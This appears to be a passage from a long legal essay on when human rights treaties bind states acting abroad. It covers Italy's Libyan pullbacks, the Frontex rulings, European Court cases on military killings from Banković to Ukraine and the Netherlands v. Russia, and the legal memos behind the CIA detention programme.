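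For that last finding, the European judges had to answer a question similar to the one in *Sale*. Italy argued that a state could not "expel" people who had never entered its territory. The Court accepted that expulsion usually starts from a state's territory, but held that a state exercising jurisdiction at sea can carry out a collective expulsion there. It reasoned that otherwise people who had risked their lives at sea would have less protection than those who came by land. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque criticised the Supreme Court's reading of Article 33 in a separate opinion.

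The judgments are legally consistent because the European Court applied a different treaty, whose duties depend on jurisdiction rather than on the meaning of "return". Under the European test, the Haitians would have been within American jurisdiction, and so owed protection, as soon as they boarded a Coast Guard cutter, because it flies the American flag and has an American crew.

### From pushback to pullback

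Italy's operation was a pushback, a summary return by the state that people are trying to reach. In a pullback, the state that people are leaving brings them back, often at another state's request. A government such as Italy's can then get the same result without taking anyone aboard its own ships.

In February 2017 Italy signed a memorandum with Libya's UN-backed government, promising technical support to its border police and coast guard. Euronews (2025) reports that Italy has since supplied money, vessels and training. Allinson's *ECtHR clears Italy of responsibility in 2017 Libya pullbacks and deaths* adds that an Italian ship served as Libya's rescue coordination centre, and that a court in Catania said Libyan operations took place "under the aegis of the Italian navy". Statewatch's *CoE* quotes the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, who told the European Court that some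 of this help had increased returns to Libya, even though the governments knew or should have known about the dangers there.

One such operation became the case of *S.S. and Others v. Italy*. On the night of 5 November 2017, about 150 people left Libya in a rubber dinghy. Early the next morning, they sent a distress call to Italy's rescue coordination centre in Rome from 33 nautical miles off the Libyan coast. The Rome centre alerted all ships nearby and asked the Libyan centre in Tripoli to take charge. *Sea-Watch 3*, a rescue ship run by a non-governmental organisation, offered to coordinate at the scene. The Libyan centre instead gave that role to a Libyan navy vessel, the *Ras Jadir*, according to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog.

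According to Spijkerboer's *Disneyland Strasbourg* (2025), the *Ras Jadir* then manoeuvred so that people fell into the water, and its crew gave them no life vests. The crew beat people who climbed aboard and tried to stop others from swimming to *Sea-Watch 3*. A French warship, an Italian navy helicopter and an EU aircraft were all present. EU Law Analysis' *A sound legal argument but wrong medium* (2025) reports that at least twenty people died and 47 were taken back to Libya, while *Sea-Watch 3* brought 59 to Italy.

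Survivors argued that Italy was responsible both because it had foreseeably exposed people to death and ill-treatment by building up the Libyan coast guard, and because it had asked Tripoli to coordinate that morning when it could have kept control and put *Sea-Watch 3* in charge. *Seminal case on 'pullback' policy submitted by Professor Violeta Moreno-Lax*, published by Queen Mary University of London, the university of one of the survivors' lawyers, describes the policy as a way for Italy to do indirectly what *Hirsi Jamaa* had forbidden it to do directly.

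### Why the Court found no jurisdiction

The European Court declared the case inadmissible in a decision published on 12 June 2025. It found that the people in the dinghy had never come within Italian jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether Italy had behaved properly.

Italy met neither of the usual tests for jurisdiction abroad. It did not control that part of the sea. It did not control the people either, because no Italian had taken hold of them and the *Ras Jadir* had ignored requests from the Italian helicopter to take more care. Italy's money and equipment did not show that it had "taken over Libya's public-authority powers", in the words Euronews quotes. ECHR Blog (2025) notes that starting the rescue procedure did not create jurisdiction. The Court thought that if it did so, states would have a reason to avoid taking part in rescues.

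The survivors wanted the foreseeable consequences of Italy's conduct to establish jurisdiction. *Soering* did not support this position, because Soering was in a British prison and therefore within British jurisdiction, whatever the consequences of handing him over.

Other bodies have taken a similar view. In October 2013, more than 200 people drowned in a shipwreck after calling Rome for help. The UN Human Rights Committee found, in a decision published in 2021, that the calls, Italy's involvement in the rescue and the presence of an Italian navy ship nearby had created a "special relationship of dependency" between the passengers and Italy. Spijkerboer also cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted in 2017 that a state can have jurisdiction over people abroad if activities under its control foreseeably harm them.

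Allinson objects that the European Court asked whether Italy controlled the Libyan crew, when it should have asked whether Italy controlled the victims. This is a fair point of law, but it might not have changed the result, because on the Court's narrow view of control Italy did not control the people in the water. According to EU Law Analysis, the survivors' theory was too ambitious for the facts. Their case would have been much stronger if an Italian officer had been giving orders to the *Ras Jadir*, rather than being ignored by its crew.

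The Court's worry about discouraging rescue is reasonable for a coordinator who answers the phone and alerts nearby ships, but it is harder to apply to Italy's conduct as a whole. Spijkerboer replies that the law already discourages rescue, because since *Hirsi Jamaa* Italy has gone to great lengths to avoid picking people up. A state whose navy lifts a man out of the water owes him an examination of his case and a remedy, and it may have to let him ashore for both. It owes him nothing under the Convention if it instead gives a patrol boat to a neighbour that will fetch him back. Italy therefore has a legal incentive to involve its own sailors as little as possible with the people in the boat.

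A wider rule would also have drawbacks. European governments train and equip police forces and armies in many countries. If foreseeable harm were enough to bring people under the Convention, each of those programmes could extend it to people thousands of miles away. Despite his criticism, Spijkerboer also takes seriously the fear that governments might leave the Convention if the Court asks too much of them.

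### Helping another state to do wrong

The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025) notes that other rules still governed the events, including the law of the sea, refugee law and the law of state responsibility, but that the Court had no power to enforce them. The Court did not say that Italy had acted lawfully.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for doing so if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had the helping state committed it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in 2001 in Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice has since treated it as customary law. The rule does not require proof that the helping state controlled the victim. In Italy's case, a judge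 would ask whether the *Ras Jadir*'s crew breached duties that bind both countries, whether Italian aid contributed significantly to the breach, and whether Italy knew what the Libyans were doing.

Italy would struggle to deny that it knew of the abuse in Libya, given how many reports had described it. Both countries have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention against Torture, so they share the relevant duties. The role of intention is contested, because the text of Article 16 requires only knowledge, while the Commission's commentary says that the helper must mean to facilitate the wrongful act. Italy could reply that it gave the boats for rescue and border control and did not want anyone beaten. This defence is weaker for the returns themselves, because the aid was partly meant to bring people back to Libya.

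The larger difficulty is finding a court that can hear the case. Human rights courts hear complaints from individuals, but only against a state that had jurisdiction over them. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have consented, so another government would have to bring the case for the survivors. It also refuses to decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not taking part. It could not find that Italy helped Libya break the law without finding that Libya broke it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Judging a Ghost* (2025) argues that Libya's absence also explains much of the *S.S.* decision, although the judges framed it as a matter of jurisdiction.

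### The Frontex judgments

Later in 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg, dealt with two claims by Syrians against Frontex, the EU's border agency. The claimants said they had reached Greece and been sent back to Turkey.

The claimants in *WS and Others* were a family who arrived in Greece in October 2016. Within days, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Dutch law firm that represents them, Greece and Frontex flew them to Turkey before they could apply for asylum and without any decision ordering their return. They later fled to Iraq. The family sued Frontex, and the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, dismissed the claim in 2023. It held that they had chosen to leave Turkey at their own risk, so Frontex had not caused their losses.

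*Time to ring the Bell* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) explains why the higher court disagreed with the General Court, which had judged the family as if they were experienced business people weighing a risk. Leaving Turkey might have been a reasonable response to their situation, and if so, it did not break the link between the return flight and the harm. Frontex also had its own duty to check that a written, enforceable return decision existed for everyone on board. It could not avoid that duty by saying that Greece was in charge and that its own role was technical support.

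The other claimant, Alaa Hamoudi, alleged that Greek officers had put him back out to sea from the island of Samos in April 2020 while a Frontex aircraft flew overhead. He had little proof, because officials who carry out a pushback do not issue documents. The Court of Justice held that requiring full proof would give Frontex a "de facto immunity". A claimant need only produce initial evidence that the pushback took place, that Frontex took part and that he was there. His own testimony and a press report could be enough. The General Court must then use its powers to obtain the relevant information from Frontex.

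Neither judgment awarded damages. Both cases went back to the General Court, which has to decide what Frontex did and what harm followed. But the claims have passed the stage at which *S.S.* failed. The claimants were suing an EU agency under EU law over its own duties, so they did not have to prove jurisdiction under Article 1 of the European Convention. Carlier and Frasca point out that, as a result, European judges now examine pushbacks closely but leave pullbacks alone. They suggest that the Strasbourg court adopt the Luxembourg court's approach to evidence. Where a state has paid for and supported another state's border force, judges would presume a link between the supporting state and the abuse, and the supporting state could use its own records to rebut that presumption.

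This would give survivors a way to obtain documents that only the government holds. It would not by itself settle *S.S.*, where much of Italy's support was already public and the dispute was over whether such support amounts to jurisdiction.

### The governments' defence

Governments defend interception first as a way of saving lives. The White House said in 1992 that returning the Haitians was necessary to protect them, because their boats were not equipped for a 600-mile journey and eighteen people had drowned in one week. It urged those who feared persecution to apply at the American embassy in Port-au-Prince. Italy and the EU likewise say their support for the Libyan coast guard increases rescue capacity. Governments also want to put smugglers out of business, an aim included in both the American agreement with Haiti and Italy's memorandum with Libya.

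Italy's third argument was that the dinghy was in Libya's search and rescue zone, where Tripoli was responsible for coordination. Verfassungsblog's *Externalising Migration Control* (2025) reports that Italy said it had followed the international convention on search and rescue. On this view, overruling Tripoli's choice of ship would have been interference. The convention does encourage states to share responsibility by zone, but a rescue zone on the high seas is not a state's territory. It also requires the states involved to see that survivors reach a place of safety.

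The danger of the crossing is a good reason to stop an unseaworthy boat, but it does not show that the passengers must go back to the country they fled. In 1994 the Clinton administration stopped returning Haitians directly and gave them temporary refuge at Guantánamo without admitting them to the United States. Most went home after American troops restored Aristide to power that autumn.

Governments can reply that taking rescued people to any safe place will encourage more people to set out, and that more of them will then drown. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by route. But if failing to reach Italy is enough to deter people, taking them to a safe place elsewhere should deter them too. If only a return to Libya deters them, the policy depends on the conditions there, and Article 3 would have forbidden Italy to expose them to those conditions for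 any purpose if they had been aboard an Italian ship.

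## Killing and detaining people abroad: from Belgrade to Ukraine

The survivors in *S.S. and Others* lost because no Italian had physical control of them. Military operations abroad make the question of control harder. Soldiers clearly control a prisoner they hold. A missile crew has even more power over a person it kills, but only for a moment, and it may not know she is there. In four rulings between 2001 and 2025, the European Court of Human Rights went back and forth on whether the Convention protects people killed this way.

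### The bombing of Serbian television

In spring 1999 NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, over the conflict in Kosovo. The European Court of Human Rights' *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001) records that a missile from a NATO aircraft hit a building of Radio Televizije Srbije, the state broadcaster, in Belgrade shortly after two in the morning on 23 April. Two of the building's four floors collapsed. Sixteen people were killed and another sixteen seriously injured. Vlastimir and Borka Banković, whose daughter Ksenija was killed, brought a case with one survivor and relatives of three other victims. They sued seventeen NATO members, but not the United States or Canada, which are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

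The families argued that a state's duties should match the control it has. Turkey had occupied northern Cyprus with a large army, so the Court had held that it owed people there every right in the Convention. The families thought a state that only drops a bomb on Belgrade should answer for its decision to kill the people in the building, but they did not ask it to run the city's schools and courts, which it could not do.

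The governments replied that this would turn jurisdiction into a matter of cause and effect. Anyone a state harmed, anywhere in the world, would be within its jurisdiction because of the harm alone, and the word "jurisdiction" in Article 1 would be redundant.

The Court agreed with the governments and unanimously declared the case inadmissible. It held that jurisdiction was "essentially territorial", with a few exceptions such as occupation, embassies and ships flying the state's flag. It saw no basis in the text for duties that could be "divided and tailored" to fit each operation. No government had ever suspended Convention rights for a military mission abroad, which suggested that none had thought the Convention applied there. Yugoslavia also lay outside the "legal space" of the Convention's members. The Court rejected a comparison with Soering because he had been on British soil.

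The Court's reasoning in *Banković* makes a person's protection depend on the weapon used. The governments accepted that arresting somebody on foreign soil was a classic exercise of jurisdiction. If NATO troops had landed in Belgrade, arrested the station's technicians and then shot them, the victims would have been protected. Because a missile killed them instead, they had no claim. This is a better objection than the one in *Admissibility of the Application by Vlastimir and Borka Banković*, a commentary on the case, which says the Court restricted Convention rights "without an acceptable explanation". That criticism is harsh, because the Court gave several explanations.

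Two other international courts did not rule on the bombing either. The prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia decided in June 2000 not to open an investigation into the air campaign, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice found that it could not hear Yugoslavia's cases against eight NATO members.

### Six deaths in Basra

British troops took part in the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 and then occupied the south-east of the country. The Law Society of Scotland's *Why the Strasbourg court upheld a case against the UK* describes how six Iraqi civilians died in the Basra area between May and November that year. British soldiers shot three of them. A fourth died in a firefight between soldiers and unknown gunmen. Soldiers arrested and beat the fifth and forced him into the Shatt al-Arab river, where he drowned. The sixth, a hotel receptionist called Baha Mousa, died in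 British custody.

Britain accepted that it owed Mousa Convention duties because he was in a British military prison. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, followed *Banković* and ruled that Iraqis shot by British patrols were outside British jurisdiction.

The European Court of Human Rights disagreed by seventeen votes to none in *Case of Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011). As the occupying power, Britain had taken over some of the work of an Iraqi government, above all responsibility for security in the south-east. The court held that in those exceptional circumstances, British soldiers exercised authority and control over the people they killed during security operations. It found that Britain had breached the right to life by failing to investigate five of the deaths properly. Mousa's father no longer made that complaint, because a public inquiry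 into his son's death was under way.

The Court departed here from two parts of *Banković*. It accepted that a state's duties could be "divided and tailored", so that a state which controls a person but not the area owes that person only the rights relevant to the situation. It also applied the Convention in Iraq, far outside the Convention's legal space.

But the Court did not overrule *Banković*, and its compromise is odd. A soldier aiming at a man has the same power over him whether or not the soldier's government polices the province. On the Court's reasoning, that government might have owed the man nothing if the soldier had fired a few weeks earlier, during the invasion. Judge Giovanni Bonello agreed with the result but wanted a simpler rule, under which a state has jurisdiction whenever it has the power to respect or breach a right.

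In *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) the Court loosened the requirement a little. The Netherlands was not an occupying power in Iraq, but the Court held that people passing through a checkpoint its troops ran as part of their security mission were within Dutch jurisdiction.

The Court has had much less difficulty with detention. British troops captured Tarek Hassan in Iraq in April 2003, and Britain later argued that the Convention did not apply while the war was still going on. The Court rejected this argument in *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014). It then interpreted the right to liberty in light of the Geneva Conventions, which allow an army to hold prisoners of war, and held by thirteen votes to four that Britain had not breached that right.

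Soering's protection against being handed over to face inhuman treatment also applies to prisoners a state holds abroad. In December 2008 Britain handed two Iraqis accused of murdering British soldiers to an Iraqi court that could sentence them to death. The Strasbourg court had asked Britain not to, and in *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi* (2010) it found that Britain had breached Article 3.

### Georgia and the "context of chaos"

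In August 2008 Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war that began over South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. The European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that the events of the active fighting, from 8 to 12 August, fell outside Russia's jurisdiction, and by sixteen to one that events after the ceasefire fell within it (*Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict*, 2021). By then, Russia had effective control over South Ossetia, Abkhazia and a "buffer zone", according to the Council of Europe's *Grand Chamber ruling concerning an inter-State application*.

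The majority reasoned, sensibly, that when enemy armies are fighting for an area "in a context of chaos", neither of them controls it. It then held that the same chaos "excludes any form of 'State agent authority and control' over individuals". This second conclusion does not follow from the first, because disorder in a village does not show that a pilot lacks control over where he drops his bombs.

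The majority also cited the large number of victims and incidents, the difficulty of establishing the facts, and the existence of a separate body of law for war. They wrote that governments should give the Court the necessary legal basis if they wanted it to judge active hostilities abroad.

Just Security called this a "perplexing turn" in the case law, and Verfassungsblog's *Human Rights in the Line of Fire* (2021) said that it left "white spots on the map of human rights protection in Europe". In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights still required Russia to investigate deaths from the active phase, with the strange result that Russia breached the Convention by failing to investigate killings that the Convention had not prohibited.

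The Court kept an exception for "isolated and specific acts" of violence at close quarters. Eight months later, in *Carter v. Russia*, it held Russia responsible for killing the defector Alexander Litvinenko with poisoned tea in London in 2006. A state could thus be held responsible for poisoning one man abroad but owe no duty to people in a street it had shelled. The Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of war and human rights, later warned the Court not to give states an incentive to fight on a large scale.

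### Ukraine and the downing of MH17

The next test came from four applications against Russia, three by Ukraine and one by the Netherlands. The Court held a hearing on the first of them on 26 January 2022, less than a month before Russia's full-scale invasion. Russia later stopped taking part in the proceedings. It ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022 but remained responsible under it for what it had done before that date.

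The Dutch case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Russian Buk launcher brought it down over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. Jurisdiction was easier to establish in this case. Pro-Russian separatists held both the launch site and the area where the plane came down. Because the Court had already found that Russia controlled the territory through them, and also found no context of chaos, the older test of territorial control was enough.

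The European Court of Human Rights' *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025) announced unanimous findings on 9 July. Russia had breached the right to life by doing nothing to ensure that the missile crew accurately verified their target. It had also obstructed the international investigation, and its continued denials had made the families' suffering severe enough to count as inhuman treatment.

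Shelling was a harder case, because the victims were in places that Ukraine still held. UN monitors had recorded 3,405 civilian deaths in the conflict from April 2014 to January 2022 and another 6,306 in the first eight months of the invasion. The judges thought the true numbers were considerably higher and that military attacks had caused most of the deaths. If they had applied *Georgia v. Russia (II)* as it stood, most of these people would have had no protection under the Convention.

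The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) avoids that result by relying on *Al-Skeini*, the Basra case, and *Jaloud*. It treats both as cases in which a state took on responsibility across an area without fully controlling it. The judges found that Russia had planned and directed the fighting in eastern Ukraine since the spring of 2014 to take territory from the Ukrainian government and keep it. They regarded the 2022 invasion as an escalation of the same strategy. Attacks planned on such a scale, they said, were "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". They held, again unanimously, that by carrying out these attacks Russia had "assumed a degree of responsibility" over the people affected, who were therefore within its jurisdiction.

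They also found that Russia had attacked civilians indiscriminately, citing the strikes on a maternity ward and a theatre in Mariupol and on the railway station at Kramatorsk. They held that Russia should have ensured that civilians in besieged cities had water, food, heat, medical help and a safe way out.

The outcome is easier to defend than the reasoning. British soldiers in Basra had taken over the job of keeping order, but Russian gunners shelling a Ukrainian city had taken over nothing there, and Russia's intention to govern the residents later did not give it power over them at the time. The argument is also nearly circular, because it says Russia owed the victims duties because of a responsibility it assumed by attacking them. That is not far from the cause-and-effect theory that the Court rejected in *Banković*. The University of Nottingham's Human Rights Law Centre had urged the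 judges to overrule *Georgia v. Russia (II)* openly, but they chose a version of the approach it had advised against, which was to fit the attacks into that judgment's supposed exceptions.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Dismantling the Chaos Exception*, a commentary in JURIST, takes it to mean that any state launching calculated military operations may now be accountable under the Convention, whether or not it occupies territory. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, likewise thinks that sustained, organised attacks are now enough for the Convention to apply.

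The text supports a narrower reading. The Court was dealing with eight years of attacks by one Council of Europe member on another, aimed at taking its land. It called the invasion a watershed that required it to "reflect anew" on its role. The bombing of the Belgrade television station was carefully planned, but NATO was not trying to govern Belgrade, and Yugoslavia was not then a party to the Convention. Strasbourg Observers (2025) adds that the Ukraine case did not involve two armies shelling each other in chaos, as in Georgia, so the exclusion may still apply to that kind of fighting.

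The Court remains generally cautious. The European Court of Human Rights' *Overview of the Case-Law 2025* (2026) describes the Court's judgment, given the next day, in the case of Caster Semenya, a South African runner who had challenged athletics rules on testosterone before the Swiss courts. The Court held that her appeal brought her within Swiss jurisdiction for the right to a fair hearing, but not for her complaints about private life and discrimination.

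Few people expected Russia to obey. In the Harvard International Review's *International Law and the War in Ukraine*, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic predicted before the judgment that Russia would ignore it, but thought the case could still have longer-term effects. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond the Fog of War* (2025) notes that about 9,500 individual applications arising from the same events were still pending before the Court.

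### Wider tests, and the climate case

The UN Human Rights Committee reads the Covenant more broadly. Under its General Comment 36, a state has jurisdiction over anyone whose right to life its military or other activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", even if it neither holds the person nor controls the area. This wording still limits the test, since a government that sells rifles to an ally may have only an indirect part in how the ally uses them.

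The Inter-American Court's 2017 test, control over the source of the harm, comes from an opinion Colombia requested on cross-border environmental damage. When a factory in one country poisons a river that flows into another, the people downstream have a claim against the first country if it had effective control over the activity.

The Inter-American Commission, which screens cases for that court, had reached a similar result in 1999 in a case about an armed attack. Cuban fighter jets had shot down two small civilian planes in international airspace in February 1996, killing four men. The Commission found that Cuba's agents had placed the men under their authority.

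In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, six young people from Portugal tried to persuade the European Court to move in this direction. They argued that greenhouse gas emissions from all 33 states were worsening the heatwaves and wildfires that threatened their health. They were clearly within Portugal's jurisdiction, but the Court rejected their case against Portugal because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. For the other 32 states, they argued that a government has jurisdiction over people when it controls their *interests*, such as health, even if it does not control the people themselves.

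In April 2024 the Court refused, although it accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory and that these emissions have effects abroad. Almost anyone on earth could make the same claim against almost any member state, and the Court feared turning the Convention into a global climate treaty. It noted that the Inter-American Court used a different notion of jurisdiction.

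This worry is reasonable for emissions, which millions of people produce and which harm everybody a little, but it is a poor reason to refuse protection against a missile that one government fires at one address. A test that required a direct causal link could separate the two cases. So far, the European Court has preferred to ask whether the state had control over people or territory.

### Milanovic's two kinds of duty

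Milanovic proposed another solution in his book *Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Treaties* (2011). A government always controls its own pilots, even over a foreign city it doesn't control, so he divides a state's duties into two kinds. Negative duties forbid it to do things such as torture people or kill them arbitrarily, and he thinks a state owes these to everyone, everywhere. Positive duties require it to protect people from others, for example by passing laws and policing the streets. A state can do that only where it controls the territory, so it owes these duties in full only there.

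On this view, the NATO members had a duty not to kill Ksenija Banković arbitrarily in Belgrade, but they did not have to protect her from the city's criminals. Harold Koh's memorandum made a similar distinction, but Milanovic drops Koh's requirement of authority or effective control.

Milanovic's scheme removes the odd distinctions between bombs, bullets and poison, and it answers the governments' complaint that they cannot secure rights in places they do not run. It has two main weaknesses. The Covenant uses separate verbs for the two kinds of duty, "respect" and "ensure", but Article 1 of the European Convention uses only "secure" and ties it to jurisdiction. The two kinds of duty are also hard to separate in practice, because a state that must not kill arbitrarily must also plan its attacks with care and investigate deaths afterwards. Milanovic would extend some of these supporting duties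 abroad too. His scheme would not clearly have helped the survivors in *S.S.*, because Libyan sailors, not Italy's own agents, harmed them.

### One missile under each test

Suppose a European state's aircraft fires a missile at a block of flats in a foreign city where the state has no troops. The pilot is aiming at an enemy commander. The missile kills the commander and a teacher who lives next door.

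| Test | What a judge would ask | Is the teacher within the state's jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| *Banković* | Did the state control the city or exercise a government's powers there? | No |
| *Al-Skeini* | Had the state taken over security in the city, and did its forces kill her while providing it? | No |
| *Georgia v. Russia (II)* | Did the missile land during active fighting for control of the area? | No if it did. The state might still have to investigate her death. |
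| *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* | Was the strike part of a large, planned campaign to take control? | Yes if it was. Doubtful for a single strike. |
| General Comment 36 | Did the strike affect her right to life directly and foreseeably? | Yes |
| Inter-American Court | Did the state control the activity that caused the harm? | Probably yes, though the test comes from an opinion on pollution |
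| Milanovic | Did the state's own agents kill her? | Yes |

Of the European rulings, only the fourth can change the answer, and only because of the war around the strike. The teacher, the pilot and the missile stay the same. If soldiers had instead landed on the roof, arrested the teacher and flown her out, she would have been within the state's jurisdiction under every test in the table. The same would be true of a refugee whom a navy takes on board, as *Hirsi Jamaa* shows.

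### The governments' objections

Jurisdiction settles only whether the state owes the teacher anything. The governments' strongest objections concern what would follow if courts found jurisdiction. In *Banković* they warned that European judges would review military missions all over the world, and that states might stop taking part in them. Khachatryan reports that in the Ukraine case Britain feared unlimited scrutiny of battlefield decisions. France argued that bombing and shelling were typical of armed confrontation and could not create jurisdiction over the people they hit. Even the 26 governments that intervened accepted in their common submission that a deadly use of force does not automatically create jurisdiction.

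The practical burden is manageable. The Court established the facts about Ukraine without Russia's help, using UN and other international reports, satellite images and witness accounts, though its judgment ran to almost 500 pages. A government that takes part in the case might have to reveal intelligence to explain why it chose a target.

The law of war poses the more serious difficulty. Article 2 of the Convention allows officials to kill only when it is absolutely necessary for a purpose such as defending someone from unlawful violence. But the law of war allows a soldier to kill an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment. It also permits attacks that are expected to kill civilians, if the deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. The strike on the commander could therefore be lawful in war and still breach Article 2 on its ordinary reading.

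Article 15 of the Convention lets a state derogate from the right to life for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". The Nottingham centre argued that this clause would be pointless if the Convention never applied to fighting abroad. The governments in *Banković* had read it as covering wars and emergencies at home, and they feared that a wider notion of jurisdiction would force them to derogate far more often.

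In 2025 the Court held that the law of war does not displace the Convention, and that judges should read the two together as far as possible. It didn't have to decide what happens when they conflict because, as Strasbourg Observers points out, the case did not involve attacks that were lawful under the law of war but unjustifiable under Article 2. *Hassan* suggests that the Court would adapt Article 2 to the law of war, as it adapted the right to liberty to the Geneva Conventions.

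If it did, a pilot would have to follow much the same rules as before. But his government would now have to investigate the teacher's death and, if her family sued, show a court what it had done to avoid killing her.

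## Torture outside the state's own territory: the CIA detention programme

European and UN bodies agree that a state has jurisdiction over prisoners its agents hold abroad. The United States had ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994 and made torture abroad a federal crime. Yet from 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held suspected terrorists in secret prisons in other countries and used methods on them that included near-drowning. Government lawyers defined torture so narrowly that the definition excluded these methods. They also argued that the separate ban on cruel treatment did not protect foreigners held abroad.

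### Choosing the prisons

On 17 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain terrorism suspects, in an order that did not mention interrogation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) recounts that the CIA first thought American military bases would be the best places to hold detainees. The CIA reconsidered in late March 2002, when it was about to capture Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be one of al-Qaeda's most senior leaders. On a base, the United States would have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Partly to avoid this, the CIA proposed a secret prison in a foreign country, which journalists have since identified as Thailand. Bush approved the plan.

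The CIA later kept some prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. In November 2003 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Rasul v. Bush*, a case about whether foreigners held at the base could challenge their detention in American courts. The Committee found that this prompted the CIA to move its prisoners out in early 2004.

### The 2002 definition of torture

The American torture statute applies only outside the United States, so it covered the prisoners the CIA held abroad. The penalty is up to twenty years in prison, or death if the victim dies. The CIA therefore needed advice that its methods were not torture, and it turned to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. On 1 August 2002 the head of that office, Jay Bybee, signed *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002).

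The statute covers an official who specifically intends to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering on someone in his custody. Bybee read each element narrowly. He borrowed from laws on health benefits that mention severe pain as a symptom of a medical emergency, and concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it matches the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death. This is poor reasoning, because those laws describe when a patient needs urgent treatment and do not set a minimum for severe pain. A kidney stone, for example, can cause agony without endangering the patient's life. Bybee also concluded that mental suffering had to cause harm that lasted a significant time, such as months or years.

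He also wrote that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain lacked the intent required for torture unless the pain was his "precise objective", though he conceded that a jury would probably infer the intent anyway. He argued that even an interrogator who did commit torture might escape punishment, because prosecuting him might unconstitutionally interfere with the president's conduct of the war, or because the need to prevent an attack might justify the torture. Article 2 of the Convention against Torture expressly rules out that justification.

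A second opinion, issued the same day, approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators strap a man down and pour water over a cloth on his face until he starts to suffocate. The Bybee memorandum leaked in June 2004. Jack Goldsmith, who then ran the office, withdrew it that month, but his successors continued to approve the techniques.

### The claim that foreigners abroad had no protection

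Article 16 of the Convention against Torture obliges each state to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment short of torture "in any territory under its jurisdiction". In *Application of United States Obligations Under Article 16*, Steven Bradbury (2005), by then the senior lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, considered whether this covered the CIA's prisons. He held that the phrase meant, at most, areas where the United States exercised at least *de facto* authority as the government. The CIA assured him that it interrogated nobody in such areas. Because the CIA could run a prison in a foreign country without the United States governing the land it stood on, he concluded that Article 16 did not apply.

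Bradbury also had a fallback argument. When the Senate consented to the treaty, it limited Article 16 to treatment that certain amendments to the US Constitution already prohibited. American courts had held that the relevant amendment, the Fifth, did not protect foreigners outside the country. Bradbury called this argument "strong" but did not decide whether it was right. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales was less cautious and, according to Human Rights First, told Congress in 2005 that the treaty did not prohibit cruel treatment "with respect to aliens overseas".

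On this view, an officer who kept a prisoner chained upright and awake for days would break the law if the prisoner was American but not if he was Yemeni. Abraham Sofaer, who had presented the treaty to the Senate when he was the State Department's Legal Adviser, objected in 2005 that the reservation was meant to define cruel treatment, not to limit where the ban applied.

Bradbury then considered whether the programme would be lawful if Article 16 did apply. The Fifth Amendment forbids executive conduct that "shocks the conscience". He thought that the programme did not shock the conscience, because it served a vital interest and the CIA took care to avoid serious harm. This reasoning turned the ban on cruelty into a balancing test, in which the government's reasons for hurting someone helped to make the treatment lawful.

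### What the Senate committee found

The CIA told Bradbury in 2005 that it had held 94 people and used the techniques on 28 of them. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted at least 119 prisoners over the life of the programme and found that the CIA had used the techniques on at least 39 of them. At least 26 of the prisoners did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. The CIA held one of these 26, a man with an intellectual disability, only to put pressure on a relative. It held two others because of information that another prisoner made up after interrogators used the techniques on him.

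The treatment was much harsher than the lawyers had described. Interrogators kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in painful positions, and threatened to harm some prisoners' families. According to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*, they waterboarded Abu Zubaydah 83 times. At one point he became unresponsive, with water bubbling from his mouth. In November 2002 Gul Rahman, an Afghan, died of suspected hypothermia in a prison the Committee calls COBALT, where guards had chained him half naked to a concrete floor.

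The Committee also examined whether the techniques produced useful intelligence. Seven of the 39 prisoners gave none. Others had provided accurate information before interrogators used the techniques on them. The Committee studied twenty cases that the CIA had cited as successes and found the agency's account of each fundamentally wrong. In some cases, the prisoner's information had nothing to do with the success. In the rest, the CIA already had the information from another source or had obtained it from the prisoner before using the techniques.

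In its reply, the CIA (2013) admitted that it had been unprepared, had seldom held people accountable, and had let the two psychologists who designed the techniques help judge whether they worked. But it insisted that the programme as a whole had produced unique intelligence that saved lives. It wrote that whether other methods would have obtained the same information from these prisoners "is and will forever remain unknowable".

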